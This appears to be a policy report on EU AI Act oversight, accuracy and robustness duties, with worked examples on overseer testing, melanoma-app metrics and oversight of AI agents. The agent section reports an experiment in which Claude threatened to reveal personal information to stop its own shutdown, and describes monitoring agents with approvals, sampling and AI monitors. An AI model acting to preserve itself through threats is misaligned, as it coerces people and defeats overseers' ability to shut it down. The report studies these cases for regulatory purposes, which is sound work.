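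The provider and the deployer could also split the testing. The provider would run one large experiment on the interface and publish the conditions, including the caseload and the overseers' training. Each deployer would then run a short forced-error test with its own staff and repeat it after an update. A small employer could rely on the provider's experiment if its own conditions were similar. A test with thirty planted errors is too small to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 70%, but it will usually reveal a team that catches hardly any.

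### Measuring an overseer with signal detection

Any such test needs a score. The override rate is easy to calculate from the logs, but it measures only how often people disagree with the system, not whether they are right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish signals from noise, offers a better score. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker applied it to AI oversight in a 2024 paper that Laux and Ruschemeier cite.

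The method needs two numbers. *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and *F* is the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly flags. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.60) is about 0.25 and *z*(0.10) is about −1.28.

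Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Anna reads them carefully. Ben picks 125 at random and overrides those.

| | Anna | Ben (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | 30 | 6.25 |
| Right outputs flagged, of 950 | 95 | 118.75 |
| *H* | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| *F* | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| *d′* | 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5 | 0 |
| Override rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Anna and Ben both override 12.5% of the outputs, but Anna catches almost five times as many errors, and Ben does no better than if he overrode outputs at random. An authority that looked only at the override rate would think them equally good.

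The theory behind *d′* is that each output gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average than correct ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and *d′* is the distance between their averages. The overseer flags whatever looks worse than a personal cut-off. Overseers can therefore flag more or fewer outputs by moving their cut-off, without getting any better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

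This matters for the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. Suppose a stern warning during training makes Anna more suspicious without making her better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Her *d′* stays at 1.5 while her cut-off drops, and she now catches 40 of the 50 errors. The company could report that its training raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%. But she also wrongly flags about 232 right outputs instead of 95. Catching 10 more errors at the rate of 137 more false flags is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 14 times as much harm as a false flag.

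Even a good *d′* doesn't guarantee that oversight improves the final decisions. If the outputs are yes-or-no answers and an override reverses them, Anna, at her original performance, leaves 20 errors uncorrected and creates 95 new ones, for a total of 115 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without her. If a flag instead sends the case to a colleague who always decides it correctly, only the 20 missed errors remain. A test therefore has to cover both the flagging and what happens afterwards.

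The calculation also requires somebody to know which outputs were wrong, which is difficult in hiring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, gives the example of a system that scores applicants' fit from recorded interviews. The main risk is that the system underrates an applicant. The framework lists later job performance as an outcome, but an employer never sees how the people it turned away would have performed, so its records lack the errors that matter most. Planted errors avoid this problem, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

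### What experiments with overseers have found

The largest of the recent experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

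Participants followed the advice in about 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. They rejected nearly half of the recommendations, but their oversight still didn't prevent the generic system from discriminating. This is a real-life example of the problem with override rates. These results aren't enough to calculate a *d′*, because both rates are averages over good and bad advice. But professionals who could recognise discriminatory advice should have followed the discriminatory system less often.

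Changing the AI helped more than adding the overseer. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, according to the European Commission (2025), though some bias remained because participants brought their own. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness. Better explanations or a clearer interface won't help much with that, since an overseer may understand that a recommendation is unfair and accept it anyway. The Commission concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

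*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compares recruiters who search for candidates manually with recruiters who receive AI recommendations, using a gender-fairness score on which higher is fairer. The recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters reviewed them, the score was 0.791, compared with 0.813 for recruiters who searched without recommendations. Review closed about four fifths of the gap between the AI and recruiters searching on their own. The highest scores came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched manually.

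Oversight clearly helped compared with using the AI alone. An employer whose recruiters used to search by hand would see slightly less fair results at the review stage, but perhaps fairer results overall if the recruiters kept searching afterwards. The score describes the whole group of selected candidates, so it doesn't show how often recruiters corrected a bad recommendation. And if recruiters who skip recommendations differ from those who use them, some of the difference in results may come from the recruiters rather than the AI.

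The two sets of results are compatible. The recruiters in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* could find other candidates, which may be a more effective remedy than accepting or rejecting the AI's choice. This explanation is only a guess, because the tasks and measures also differ in other ways.

Older research suggests that the results of a single test soon go out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. An overseer misled in this way makes the outcome worse, even though the law counts them as a safeguard. A good experiment therefore needs a group that works without the AI, to show whether people would have made the same errors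 on their own.

### Annex 22 and medicine manufacture

The rules on medicine manufacture treat the human overseer differently. Draft Annex 22 would add AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, for example models used to accept or reject products. The wording discussed here comes from *Annex 22*, the consultation draft published by PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates that helped write it.

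The draft allows a manufacturer to test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records and, for critical processes, may have to review or test every output.

This is a clear advance on Article 14, which only requires that an overseer be able to act. A factory that already checks how reliably its inspectors spot cracked vials can use the same methods to check inspectors who work with AI.

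PIC/S also proposes that a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to measure how well people do the job today. If inspectors now find 97% of cracked vials, a model that replaces them would have to find at least 97%. When its confidence in an answer is low, a model may return "undecided" instead, which sends the overseer the cases where help is most useful. It won't send them the wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

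The draft still doesn't specify how much less testing a human operator justifies, or how much consistency is enough. It is also unclear how the benchmark applies when a person and a model work together. Suppose a model finds 95% of cracked vials and the operator finds 60% of the ones it misses. Together they find 98%, which is better than the old 97%. But the draft sets the criteria for "a model", so on a literal reading this model fails because it finds only 95% on its own.

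In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an error that careful operator monitoring would not have revealed. A client used an AI tool to rate how serious manufacturing incidents were. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When they compared several months of ratings by site, they found that no incident at one site had ever been rated high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words familiar from that data, such as "sterile", it rated the incident low or medium.

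A test with planted errors might also have missed this, because a reviewer who sees one plausible rating has nothing to compare it with. A review of the totals exposed the problem. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data wasn't used to train it.

Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026. The consultation, which ran from July to October 2025, drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027.

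The final version may also cover more kinds of AI. The draft excludes generative AI from critical uses, along with any model that keeps learning or can give different answers to the same input. Many commenters objected. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the responsible EMA working group, said the drafters were considering whether to judge models by their impact instead of their type. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the agency then asked experts how much human oversight a generative model still needs once it has technical guardrails, and whether some decisions are too critical for generative AI under any combination of oversight and guardrails. If the final text allows such models in critical uses, the provisions on operators will matter much more, because manufacturers can't test a model with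 unpredictable outputs as conclusively as the draft assumes.

### AI agents that act faster than people can review

Most oversight arrangements assume that a system produces an output and a person then looks at it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point about the three usual models, in which people approve each decision, step in on exceptions, or review overall performance. AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, don't fit this pattern well.

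Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, illustrate the problem with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. The agent found suppliers and stocked what people asked for, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave a discount to almost anyone who pressed for one. No single action was disastrous, but the shop lost money overall. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it gave away a games console and lost over $1,000.

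Gardhouse and colleagues consider the AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They also point out that many agents aren't high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them. It probably doesn't cover a shop agent, but it would normally cover an agent that screens job applications and decides who gets an interview.

If Article 14 required a person to approve each action, fast agents would be practically impossible to use lawfully in high-risk areas. Suppose the hiring agent takes 1,200 actions an hour, including reading files, looking things up and sending emails. A person who needs 30 seconds per action can review 120 an hour, so the agent would need ten full-time overseers. AESIA's advice to confirm every action suggests such a requirement, although its examples involve one proposal at a time.

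Article 14 doesn't require this. Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. Since a person can only reverse something that has already happened, the article allows review after the fact, at least where reversal is possible. But oversight must be commensurate with the system's "level of autonomy", so a provider can't argue that an agent needs less oversight because it was built to work alone.

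Three ways of overseeing agents seem compatible with this reading, though no court has ruled on any of them.

Approval points make the agent wait for a person's approval before certain actions, such as rejecting a candidate. They suit actions that are serious or hard to undo. If the hiring agent proposes 24 rejections an hour, one overseer has two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read a short application. Approval points work badly if the list of actions that need approval grows until the overseer is clicking "approve" all day. They also miss harm that builds up from many small actions, like the shop's discounts.

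Sampling means that overseers review a random selection of actions afterwards. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, an overseer checks 200 of them, and the overseer recognises 60% of the errors, as Anna did. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.60)^200, or about 70%. If only 0.1% of actions are wrong, the chance falls to about 11%. Sampling is therefore reasonable for finding common faults but poor for finding rare ones, and it protects people only if the company can correct the damage. An applicant who has already lost the job gets little from a correction. Reviewers should also look at totals, such as rejections by age group, because the medicine manufacturer's problem appeared only there.

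Limits on actions cap what the agent can do before a person steps in. If the agent can send 20 rejection letters a minute and an overseer takes five minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, 100 people get a letter. With a cap of two letters a minute, ten do. Ordinary software outside the agent should enforce the cap, so it holds even when the agent makes a mistake. A cap alone probably doesn't satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight by natural persons. It contributes to oversight when it gives a person time to act, or when a case goes to a person once the agent reaches the cap.

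A sensible design for the hiring agent would use all three methods, with approval for rejections, a cap on messages, and sampling for everything else. A provider could also use a second AI system to monitor the first and flag suspicious actions for people to examine. This may be the only practical way to cover 1,200 actions an hour. But the second system can't be the overseer in the legal sense, and the console that the shop agent gave away shows that such a system can fail too. The provider would have to test what the AI monitor and the person catch together, because the person never sees what the monitor lets through.

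The stop function also needs more thought for agents, because an agent halted halfway through a task may have cancelled a candidate's old interview without booking the new one. An agent is in a safe state when it has either finished or undone whatever it started, and a person can see which. A provider can test this as with the traffic lights, by stopping the agent at hundreds of random moments and checking what it leaves behind.

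## "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article does not give numbers for these levels, but providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for deployers.

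"Accuracy" here means how well a system does its task, not only the share of its answers that are right. This broad definition comes from the Commission's request for standards. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had warned in 2022 that the draft Act relied on a misleading metric, since a cancer test can have high accuracy and still miss many cancers. The broad definition addresses that complaint but leaves providers with more to decide. Schnurr (2025) points out in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* that even speed can count as accuracy if a slow answer causes harm, as it might in a connected car.

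### Choosing a metric

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues break the question of whether a model is accurate enough into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result to accept. Each choice includes a judgement about which harms matter most. Their main example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

Suppose 10,000 people use such an app and 20 of them have melanoma. An app that answers "no" to everybody is right 9,980 times, so it is 99.8% accurate, but it finds no cancers. An app with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people with melanoma) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of the people without it) finds 18 of the 20 cancers and raises 998 false alarms. It is right 9,000 times, so it is only 90% accurate.

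| Metric | What it measures | Always "no" | The real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 99.8% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of melanomas found | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of people without melanoma whom the app clears | 100% | 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who have melanoma | None flagged | 1.8% (18 of 1,016) |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 90% |
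| F1 score | Precision and recall combined through their harmonic mean | 0% | 3.5% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random harmless mole | 50% | Depends on the scores behind the answers |

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about a real app advertised with the same figure, 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer. The wording suggests that this is the share of "no" answers that are right, which is yet another metric, and the useless app scores 99.8% on it too. The claim would be more impressive if it were about patients whose doctors had already found a suspicious mole, because more of them have cancer.

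Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so an app that flags everybody scores 100%, and precision doesn't count missed cancers. The AI Act doesn't prescribe a metric, but the provider has to list its metrics in the technical documentation and justify them for the specific system. Machine-learning teams may find this unfamiliar because they mostly use metrics to pick the best of several models, and even the best one can be too poor to use on patients.

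### How many false alarms a missed cancer is worth

A provider that reports both precision and recall still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Many developers avoid the decision by using a combined metric such as the F1 score, but the trade-off then depends on the formula and the app's current performance, and nobody has chosen it. At the real test's current performance, the F1 score stays the same if the app finds one more melanoma and raises about 57 more false alarms. For an app that finds 12 melanomas with 100 false alarms, one more melanoma offsets only 10 more false alarms.

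A weighted version, the F2 score, gives recall more importance. It changes the two exchange rates to about 60 and 15, so the weighting makes little difference for one app and a large difference for the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately, which lets outsiders see what the provider gave up.

A more open method is to state the harm of each kind of error. Let *C*_FP be the harm from a false positive (a false alarm) and *C*_FN the harm from a false negative (a missed melanoma). Suppose the app estimates a probability *p* that a mole is melanoma. If it flags the mole, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. If it clears the mole, the expected harm is *p* × *C*_FN. Flagging is better when

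*p* × *C*_FN > (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP,

which is the same as

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

If a missed melanoma is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the app should flag every mole with a probability above 1/101, or about 1%. The table shows how much this ratio matters. It gives the total harm among the 10,000 people, with one false alarm counting as 1.

| A missed melanoma is as bad as | Flag a mole above | Harm if the app always answers "no" | Harm with the real test | Harm if the app flags everybody |
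|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 20 | 1,000 | 9,980 |
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | 200 | 1,018 | 9,980 |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% | 2,000 | 1,198 | 9,980 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 20,000 | 2,998 | 9,980 |

The real test does less harm than no test only if a missed melanoma is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm (998 / 18). If it is 1,000 times as bad, even sending everybody to a dermatologist would be better than doing nothing.

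The formula works only if the app's probabilities are accurate, which means that about one in a hundred of the moles it rates at 1% must be melanoma. It also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. In a clinic with a waiting list, the 998th false alarm may delay somebody else's diagnosis and so do more harm than the first.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention an ethical objection to any such ratio: it may not be possible to weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. But every flagging threshold implies a ratio, even if the provider never states it. Flagging moles with more than a 2% probability of melanoma, for example, implies that a missed melanoma is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

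Article 15 leaves it to the provider, at least at first, to decide how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. This is awkward because the provider bears little of the harm from either. It might choose a low threshold because it fears lawsuits over missed cancers, while hospitals pay for the extra appointments. Patients bear most of the harm but disagree about how much worry is worth avoiding. For melanoma, a public health body probably has the best claim to decide, since such bodies already make similar decisions about who should be screened for cancer.

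Hiring has no equivalent body. An employer naturally considers what an extra interview or a bad hire would cost it, but neither figure includes the rejected applicant's loss. Under the Commission's request, however, an assessment of accuracy must take account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that sets the pass mark of its hiring software purely to save interview time therefore leaves out risks that the assessment must cover.

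### Test data that represent the patients

A test on 10,000 typical people includes only 20 melanomas. If the app finds 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 68% to 99%. The provider would need around 380 melanomas to estimate sensitivity to within three percentage points, which means testing about 190,000 people.

Providers therefore build test sets with extra melanomas. This is reasonable for measuring sensitivity, but it inflates precision. If half of the test images show melanoma, the real test has a precision of 90%, compared with 1.8% in the population above. A deployer who reads "90% precision" in the instructions and doesn't know the share of melanomas in the test set will expect nine in ten flagged patients to have cancer.

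The provider also has to decide which patients the test set must represent. The Act requires the provider to document accuracy for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used, and melanoma can look different in different populations. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in each part of the data. Whoever chooses those characteristics also decides which groups' failures the test can reveal. With four age bands, two sexes and six skin types, there are 48 combinations, so 380 melanomas average about eight per combination. A failure in one combination, such as older women with dark skin, could easily go unnoticed.

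Statistical techniques don't remove this choice. Bootstrapping, the usual way to estimate uncertainty in machine learning, draws many new samples from the same test data and records how much the score varies. If the data contain no patients with dark skin, neither will the samples, and the confidence interval will be misleadingly narrow. Splitting the data badly can also make the score misleading. When several photographs show the same patient, the provider should keep them all in either the training data or the test data, because the app may do better on patients it was trained on than on new ones.

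### When a result is good enough

The last choice is the acceptance threshold for the whole system, which is different from the probability at which the app flags a mole. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show how this threshold depends on the app's role. If a hospital replaces the yearly dermatologist check-ups of high-risk patients with the app, it should perform better than dermatologists. If the app adds a check for people who would otherwise see only a general practitioner, a lower level of performance may be enough.

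Schnurr proposes as a general rule that a system should be at least as accurate as the average human who does the task. If people already commonly use a non-AI system that is better than humans, the AI system should be at least as accurate as that system instead. A provider whose system meets this level would get a presumption of conformity. A provider whose system falls short could still sell it by proving that the benefits to society outweigh the risks, which might be possible for an app intended for a region with no dermatologists.

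The rule works well when a task has one agreed metric, but it may not give an answer when there are two. Suppose dermatologists find 85% of melanomas and clear 95% of healthy people, while the app achieves 90% on both. Among the 10,000 people, dermatologists miss three cancers and raise 499 false alarms, while the app misses two and raises 998. The app is better only if a missed cancer is more than 499 times as bad as a false alarm, so somebody still has to decide how to weigh the two errors before comparing the app with humans.

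For tasks that nobody has performed before, Schnurr suggests that accuracy could be appropriate if it is high enough to avoid causing risks to the intended users. Hardly any system would meet this standard if it were read literally, because every system makes some errors. The focus on users is also too narrow, because hiring software puts applicants at risk rather than the recruiters who use it.

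### Robustness as a specification

A melanoma app that does well on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones. The central claim of *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) is that a system can be called robust only after somebody specifies which aspect of its performance must stay stable, which disturbances it must withstand, and how large a drop is tolerable. The paper contrasts this with an existing technical report on neural networks, which describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, a demand that nobody can test.

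The relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the model. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies in which neural networks detected disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers attacked the model with six kinds of deliberately altered image. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained the model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured AUROC before and after the disturbance, but the tests were otherwise so different that the kidney model could have passed its own and still failed on images from another country.

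Here is a full specification for an invented melanoma app called Lentigo 3. All the numbers are for illustration.

| Part | What the provider writes |
|---|---|
| System and use | Lentigo 3, with which nurses in general practices photograph adults' moles; it answers "refer" or "do not refer" |
| What must stay stable | Sensitivity and specificity, with the flagging threshold fixed at 1% |
| Starting point | 90% for both, on sharp, well-lit photographs of 1,000 melanomas and 10,000 harmless moles from clinics that supplied no training data |
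| Disturbances | Room light from 100 to 1,000 lux; blur of up to 3 pixels; hair or pen marks over up to 10% of the mole; any of four listed phones |
| Tolerance | Under each disturbance, and under poor light and blur together, sensitivity falls by at most 2 percentage points and specificity by at most 5, with 95% confidence |
| Outside the range | The app gives no answer and asks for another photograph; it may do so for at most 3% of photographs within the range |
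| In use | The provider compares the share of flagged moles with the expected share every month, and tests again if it changes by more than a quarter |

A tester can carry this out by, for example, photographing the same 1,000 melanomas with and without blur. If the app's answer changes for 3% of them, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a measured fall of 1 point passes and a fall of 1.5 points fails.

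A reviewer can also criticise it. Among 10,000 people with 20 melanomas, the 2-point tolerance for sensitivity allows 0.4 more missed cancers on average, while the 5-point tolerance for specificity allows 499 more false alarms. The app's flagging threshold implies that a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. By that ratio, the tolerance for specificity permits more than 12 times as much extra harm as the tolerance for sensitivity. The provider would have to tighten the 5-point tolerance or explain it.

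Article 15 itself requires that systems be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The Commission's draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), used the unqualified phrase "shall be resilient". Perfect resilience is out of reach, and the final wording allows for that, but it doesn't specify when a provider has done enough. Lentigo's provider, for example, could always support a fifth phone or allow for darker rooms.

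Lists of methods and questions help with part of this. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends stress tests, monitoring for changes in incoming data, and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause faults under realistic conditions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist that asks providers of hiring software which numerical threshold counts as an appropriate level of robustness. To answer, a provider must at least write down a number, which an authority can then question.

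### The legal wording on robustness and cybersecurity

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the most detailed legal critique of these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. One of their concerns is that Article 15 sets two different standards, requiring an "appropriate" level of robustness but also systems that are "as resilient as possible". An engineer can meet one standard without meeting the other.

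Suppose Lentigo's provider has two versions of the app. Version A finds 90% of melanomas in sharp photographs and 70% in blurred ones. Version B finds 87% and 85%. Version B is more resilient, but it finds more melanomas overall only if more than a sixth of the photographs are blurred. If nurses blur one photograph in twenty, "as resilient as possible" points to version B even though patients would be better off with version A. "Possible" should probably be read as possible without losing the accuracy that the intended purpose requires. The phrase would then mean nearly the same as "appropriate", and a court would still have to explain why the legislature used different words.

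Nolte and colleagues also object that the Act leaves "consistently" and "lifecycle" undefined. If a hospital still uses Lentigo 3 six years after the provider's last update, it is unclear whether the lifecycle has ended and whether the provider has to keep checking the app against new phones. "Consistently" could mean that performance never falls below the declared level, or that it varies little from month to month. An app whose sensitivity rises from 90% to 95% after an update meets the first definition but arguably not the second.

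Another difficulty is that Article 15 regulates systems, while much machine-learning research tests models. A model that fails on blurred images can be part of a robust system if other software rejects those images first. A system with a robust model can still fail if a faulty camera supplies the images. Published robustness scores for a model are therefore only part of the evidence a provider needs.

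The Act separates robustness, which concerns errors and faults, from cybersecurity, which concerns attackers. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, as in the kidney-cancer study. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, and meets certain of its conditions, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This rule doesn't cover robustness, so a provider could rely on it for images altered by an attacker but would still have to show that the system copes with poorly lit images.

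Finally, robustness tests depend on the metric that the provider chose for accuracy, so a bad metric makes both results misleading. The app that always answers "no" counts as perfectly robust because its accuracy stays at 99.8% even in the dark.

### Accuracy and consistency of AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that "accuracy" and "consistency" fit AI agents badly because many of an agent's tasks have no single right answer. In their example, an agent allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Two careful officials could rank the same families differently, and no test could settle which ranking was right in the way a biopsy can check a melanoma app's answer.

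This objection is strongest against statistical accuracy. The Commission's broader definition covers how well the system performs its task, and parts of that are measurable even here. A tester can count how often the agent breaks a written eligibility rule, overlooks a document or promises a flat that doesn't exist. A panel of housing officers could also rank sample files, and the tester could check how often the agent's ranking falls outside the range of theirs. But no test can settle how much a family's time on the waiting list should count against a child's illness. The housing authority has to decide that before a tester can measure whether the agent follows the decision.

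Scoring only an agent's results also misses how it obtained them. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's emails. When it learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A test that measured only progress towards the goal might have counted this as good performance. Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model's stated reasoning may not be what shaped its behaviour.

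Gardhouse and colleagues think that consistency adds little, because people usually measure it as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same weaknesses. Consistency can even be misleading. Suppose one housing agent mishandles a random 10% of files on each run, while another always mishandles the 10% with foreign documents and handles the rest correctly. Their average accuracy is the same. The second agent is more consistent, but it is worse for families with foreign documents, who get the same wrong result however often they reapply. A tester can tell the two agents apart by running each file ten times, but not with a single pass through the test set.

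Long tasks also need separate tests. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 61% of the time (0.99^50). A provider that declares "99% accuracy" because each step is that accurate would give a very misleading picture of performance on the whole task. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes can do much better, so the provider has to measure accuracy on whole tasks rather than calculate it from the accuracy of each step.

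Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness more promising because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and doesn't require one correct answer. They object that Article 15 treats it mainly as a matter of technical faults, backups and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning, the article adds the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. This would be hard to call an error or a fault, since each station earned more. Article 15 does mention interaction with "other systems", which they suggest could require resilience where several agents interact. That reading is plausible, but a provider could reply that the agents worked as designed.

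### Thresholds for each sector or reasons from each provider

Setting thresholds for each sector would reduce several of these problems. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to link to domain-specific ones that list the relevant disturbances and suitable tests, together with a repository to which providers can add new methods. Schnurr wants guidelines or standards for individual risk domains to cover metrics, test data and, where possible, thresholds. A hospital could then compare two melanoma apps directly, and a provider would know what to aim for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is broadly consistent with this approach, since it requests "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

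Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds "cannot work" because high-risk uses are too diverse. They expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to guide the procedure and leave the hard value judgements to providers. The diversity of uses rules out a single threshold for all of them, which hardly anybody proposes, but it is a less convincing argument against a shared threshold for melanoma apps in general practices, where many similar products do the same job for similar patients.

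Choosing how narrow a sector should be is difficult. The kidney and tuberculosis studies both belong to medical imaging, but one robustness test would not have suited both. A standard for "healthcare" would be almost as vague as the Act, while separate standards for each use would take years to write and could go out of date as models improve. Schnurr adds that a threshold can keep useful systems off the market if it is too strict and fail to protect people if it is too lenient.

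Letting providers set the threshold, provided they justify it, has a different weakness. Suppose one provider treats a missed melanoma as 20 times as bad as a false alarm and another as 500 times, and both give careful reasons. An authority that reads both files can see that the providers made different value judgements, but Article 15 gives it no basis for rejecting either one.

A reasonable compromise would be for a public body in each sector to set a range for the cost ratio and leave the accuracy figures to providers. If a health authority decided that a missed melanoma is between 100 and 300 times as bad as a false alarm, every provider could work out its flagging threshold and check whether its app does less harm than current practice. The range would not need revising whenever models improved, because it depends on how errors affect patients. Unlike a fixed level of sensitivity, thresholds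 based on the range would also adapt to how common the disease is. The range would probably need to differ between countries with short and long waiting lists.

The main obstacle may be political. A health authority would have to say publicly how many false alarms it considers as bad as one missed cancer, which nobody has to do while the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy. Setting a ratio for hiring would be even harder, because employers and applicants want different ratios and no existing body has a clear mandate to choose between them.

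For some products, sector law may end up determining what counts as "appropriate". The European Union's 2026 amendment allows limits on how far Articles 9 to 15 apply to regulated products whose sector rules protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. If it includes accuracy requirements for medical devices, a melanoma app might have to meet the accuracy requirements in medical device law instead of those in Article 15.

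## "Acceptable" risk, "state of the art" and "reasonable" care

A melanoma app with an "appropriate" level of accuracy still misses some cancers. Whether a company has done enough to sell it anyway depends on three other phrases that are easy to confuse: "acceptable" risk, "state of the art" and "reasonable" care.

| Phrase | Main legal source | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" residual risk | Article 9 of the AI Act | The risk that remains after all measures |
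| "State of the art" | Article 8 of the AI Act, and much other EU product law | The company's methods, compared with the methods that exist |
| "Reasonable" care | Negligence law, and the AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 | The company's conduct, given what it could foresee and what precautions would have cost |

A company can meet one of these three standards and fail another. A developer may use the best known methods and take every sensible precaution, yet still build a system too dangerous to sell. Another may do almost no testing and, by luck, sell a product that harms nobody.

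### Residual risk under Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update its estimates with what it learns after sale. It must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and can't rely on a warning in the manual instead. It must also control the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

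The risk that remains, called the residual risk, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this or by what measure. For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance, so it is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

The duty applies to each hazard and to the system as a whole. Suppose traffic software has 40 faults, each of which causes one collision every 20 years. Each fault may look acceptable alone, but together they cause two collisions a year.

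Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. This stops a provider from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results, but the law does not set a numerical threshold.

Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. Read literally, this excludes risks that nobody can mitigate, even though such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the system. A court would probably reject that reading, because the duty covers the overall residual risk.

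### Three tests on one system

A fixed limit sets the highest risk that anyone may impose, regardless of the cost of meeting it. Compliance is easy to check, but a company already under the limit has no reason to reduce the risk further, even when doing so is cheap.

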